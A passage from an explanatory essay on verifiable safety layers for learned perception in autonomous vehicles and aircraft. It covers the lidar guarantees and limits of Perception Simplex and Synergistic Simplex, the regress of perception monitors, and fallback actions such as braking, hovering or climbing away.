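- **Height:** within 75 metres, the obstacle must be at least about half a metre tall.
- **Width:** at 75 metres, it must be just under 18 centimetres wide, and less when closer.
- **Distance:** it must be at least 6.7 metres away, because the lowest beam has to meet the road in front of it.
- **Surface:** it must return the beam, which rules out extremely reflective, absorbent or transparent surfaces.
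- **Air:** there must be no fog, rain, smoke or dust in the way (a later paper allows for these by reducing the range).

An engineer could check the first three limits with a tape measure. No comparable list exists for a camera network.

Bansal and colleagues tested the program on 16 clear-weather scenes, in which 7,565 labelled obstacles posed a risk of collision. An automatic comparison found 163 possible misses. The researchers inspected these and attributed 153 to labels that were too large or in the wrong place, and ten to a vehicle that the program had detected as two objects, which left no real misses. This result is weaker than 7,565 independent successes, because the same vehicles appear in many consecutive frames and the researchers judged the doubtful cases themselves. The proof also covers only the step that separates obstacles from the ground, not the later steps that filter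 out noise and group the points into objects.

*Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) runs this lidar program beneath a learned driving system. If the program finds an obstacle that the learned detector has missed and the car could hit, the car brakes. The safety layer does not classify the obstacle, because a car can avoid a group of objects by knowing only the space they occupy. Skipping classification also removes a source of error. In a fatal crash in Arizona in 2018, the perception system ignored a pedestrian because it kept changing its classification of them.

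The guarantee holds only up to a speed limit. A car with speed v, reaction delay L and deceleration a travels vL + v²/(2a) before it stops. In the simulation, L was 0.01 seconds and a was 7.5 metres per second squared. The speed limit for obstacles 0.75 metres tall was 17.71 metres per second, or about 64 kilometres per hour. At that speed, the car stops in about 21 metres. The lidar had a range of 100 metres, but its beams spread apart with distance, so detection of such a low obstacle was not guaranteed much beyond the stopping distance. The researchers then made the learned detector miss a stationary vehicle ahead. Below the speed limit, the results matched those of a car that braked from the start.

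This guarantee covers only obstacles that are stationary or moving away, so it does not cover a child who runs into the road. It also depends on the weather, because the lidar's range falls tenfold in haze and a hundredfold in dense fog, by the paper's rule of thumb. In dense fog, a range of 100 metres would shrink to 1 metre, which is less than the 3.9 metres at which the simulated lidar's lowest beam meets the road. The detection theorem would then not apply at any speed, and the car would need some other way to recognise the fog.

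A car that brakes for every obstacle in view may stop for a vehicle parked in the next lane. In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) reduce this unnecessary braking by letting the safety layer use a learned lane detector. The original guarantee covers failures of the obstacle detector alone, and they prove that it still holds if neither detector depends on the other's output. The safety layer may not use anything that the obstacle detector depends on, because a single fault could then disable both the detector and its backup.

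This kind of independence concerns only the flow of data. The lane detector and the obstacle detector may still use the same camera, so low sun could blind both. The paper excludes that case from its guarantee but calculates what would follow. In its example, which uses invented probabilities, a lane error directly causes an accident half the time and disables the safety layer half the time, while a missed obstacle causes an accident 80% of the time if nothing intervenes. If both detectors fail, the chance of an accident is 90% with no safety layer, 50% with the original one and 70% with the one that uses lanes. Designers therefore have to weigh the lane-based layer's fewer needless stops against its weaker protection when both detectors fail.

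### Where the regress can end

A monitor that reads images is another perception function. To rely on monitor m completely, an engineer would have to show that

whenever h(c(s, e)) ∉ M(s), m(c(s, e)) = alarm,

for all s and e. This claim involves the camera and the intended meaning of the report, so the argument against a soundness proof applies again. It is easier to satisfy than the claim about h, because false alarms do not violate it. But the only monitor that obviously satisfies it raises an alarm at every image. As with learned stand-ins for the camera, adding another network only lengthens the chain.

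The chain can end at a sensor with simpler physics. The lidar program still relies on the unproved premise that each beam returns from the first solid thing it hits, but engineers can test this premise on different materials and at different distances, and describe the main conditions in which it fails. A radar altimeter relies on a similar premise. Bansal and colleagues also assume that the sensors and brakes work, as designers of ordinary safety systems often do.

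Independent failure is a less secure assumption, because bad weather can affect both sensors, as in the earlier example of a camera and a radar in snow. Suppose a camera and a lidar each miss an obstacle once in 10,000 encounters. If a tenth of the camera's misses happen in fog that also blinds the lidar, both fail at least once in 100,000 encounters, a thousand times as often as if the misses were independent.

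The most complete answer is an action that is safe in any surroundings. A slow warehouse robot, for example, can cut its motors without knowing what is around it. Something still has to trigger the stop, and if the monitor misses the danger, the robot keeps moving. The designer can avoid this by making the stop the default, so that the motors run only while a trusted sensor confirms that the path is clear.

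Most vehicles have no action that is safe in every situation. Ferreira and colleagues write that for many practical systems, it is hard to design simple controllers that do not need learned perception. The usual fallbacks are to brake or to hand control to a person. Braking may be unsafe on a motorway, and a handover can be hazardous when the person has to react quickly.

| System | Fallback | What it requires of the surroundings |
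|---|---|---|
| Slow warehouse robot | cut the motors | very little |
| Taxiing aircraft | stop | the aircraft is not on a runway in use |
| Car on a motorway | brake | the driver behind has room to stop |
| Hovering air taxi | stay in place | nothing is flying towards it |
| Aeroplane on approach | climb away | the airspace is clear, and a usable runway is within reach |

An aeroplane in flight can't stop and wait. Climbing away from the runway gives the crew or the software more time, but the aeroplane still has to land before its fuel runs out. An air taxi can hover, but only while its battery lasts. Every fallback for either aircraft eventually depends on finding a clear place to land.

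The chain of checks then has to end at a sensor. The air taxi in *Synergistic Perception and Control Simplex for Verifiable Safe Vertical Landing* (2023) uses a classical lidar program to check its landing pad. While the pad is out of range, any lidar return must come from an obstacle. Once the pad is in range, the program compares the measured distance with the distance expected from the positions of the air taxi and the pad. The program needs no neural network, but it relies on both positions, so a navigation error could make it mistake an obstacle for the pad.
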